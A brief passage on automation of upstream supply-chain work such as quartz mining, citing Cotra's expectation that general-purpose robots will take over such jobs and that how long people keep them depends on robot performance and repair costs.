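Suppliers further up the chain, such as quartz mines, may have less reason to automate. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do much of this work without a separate effort to automate each industry. How long people keep the last of these jobs would then depend largely on how well the robots work and how much they cost to repair.
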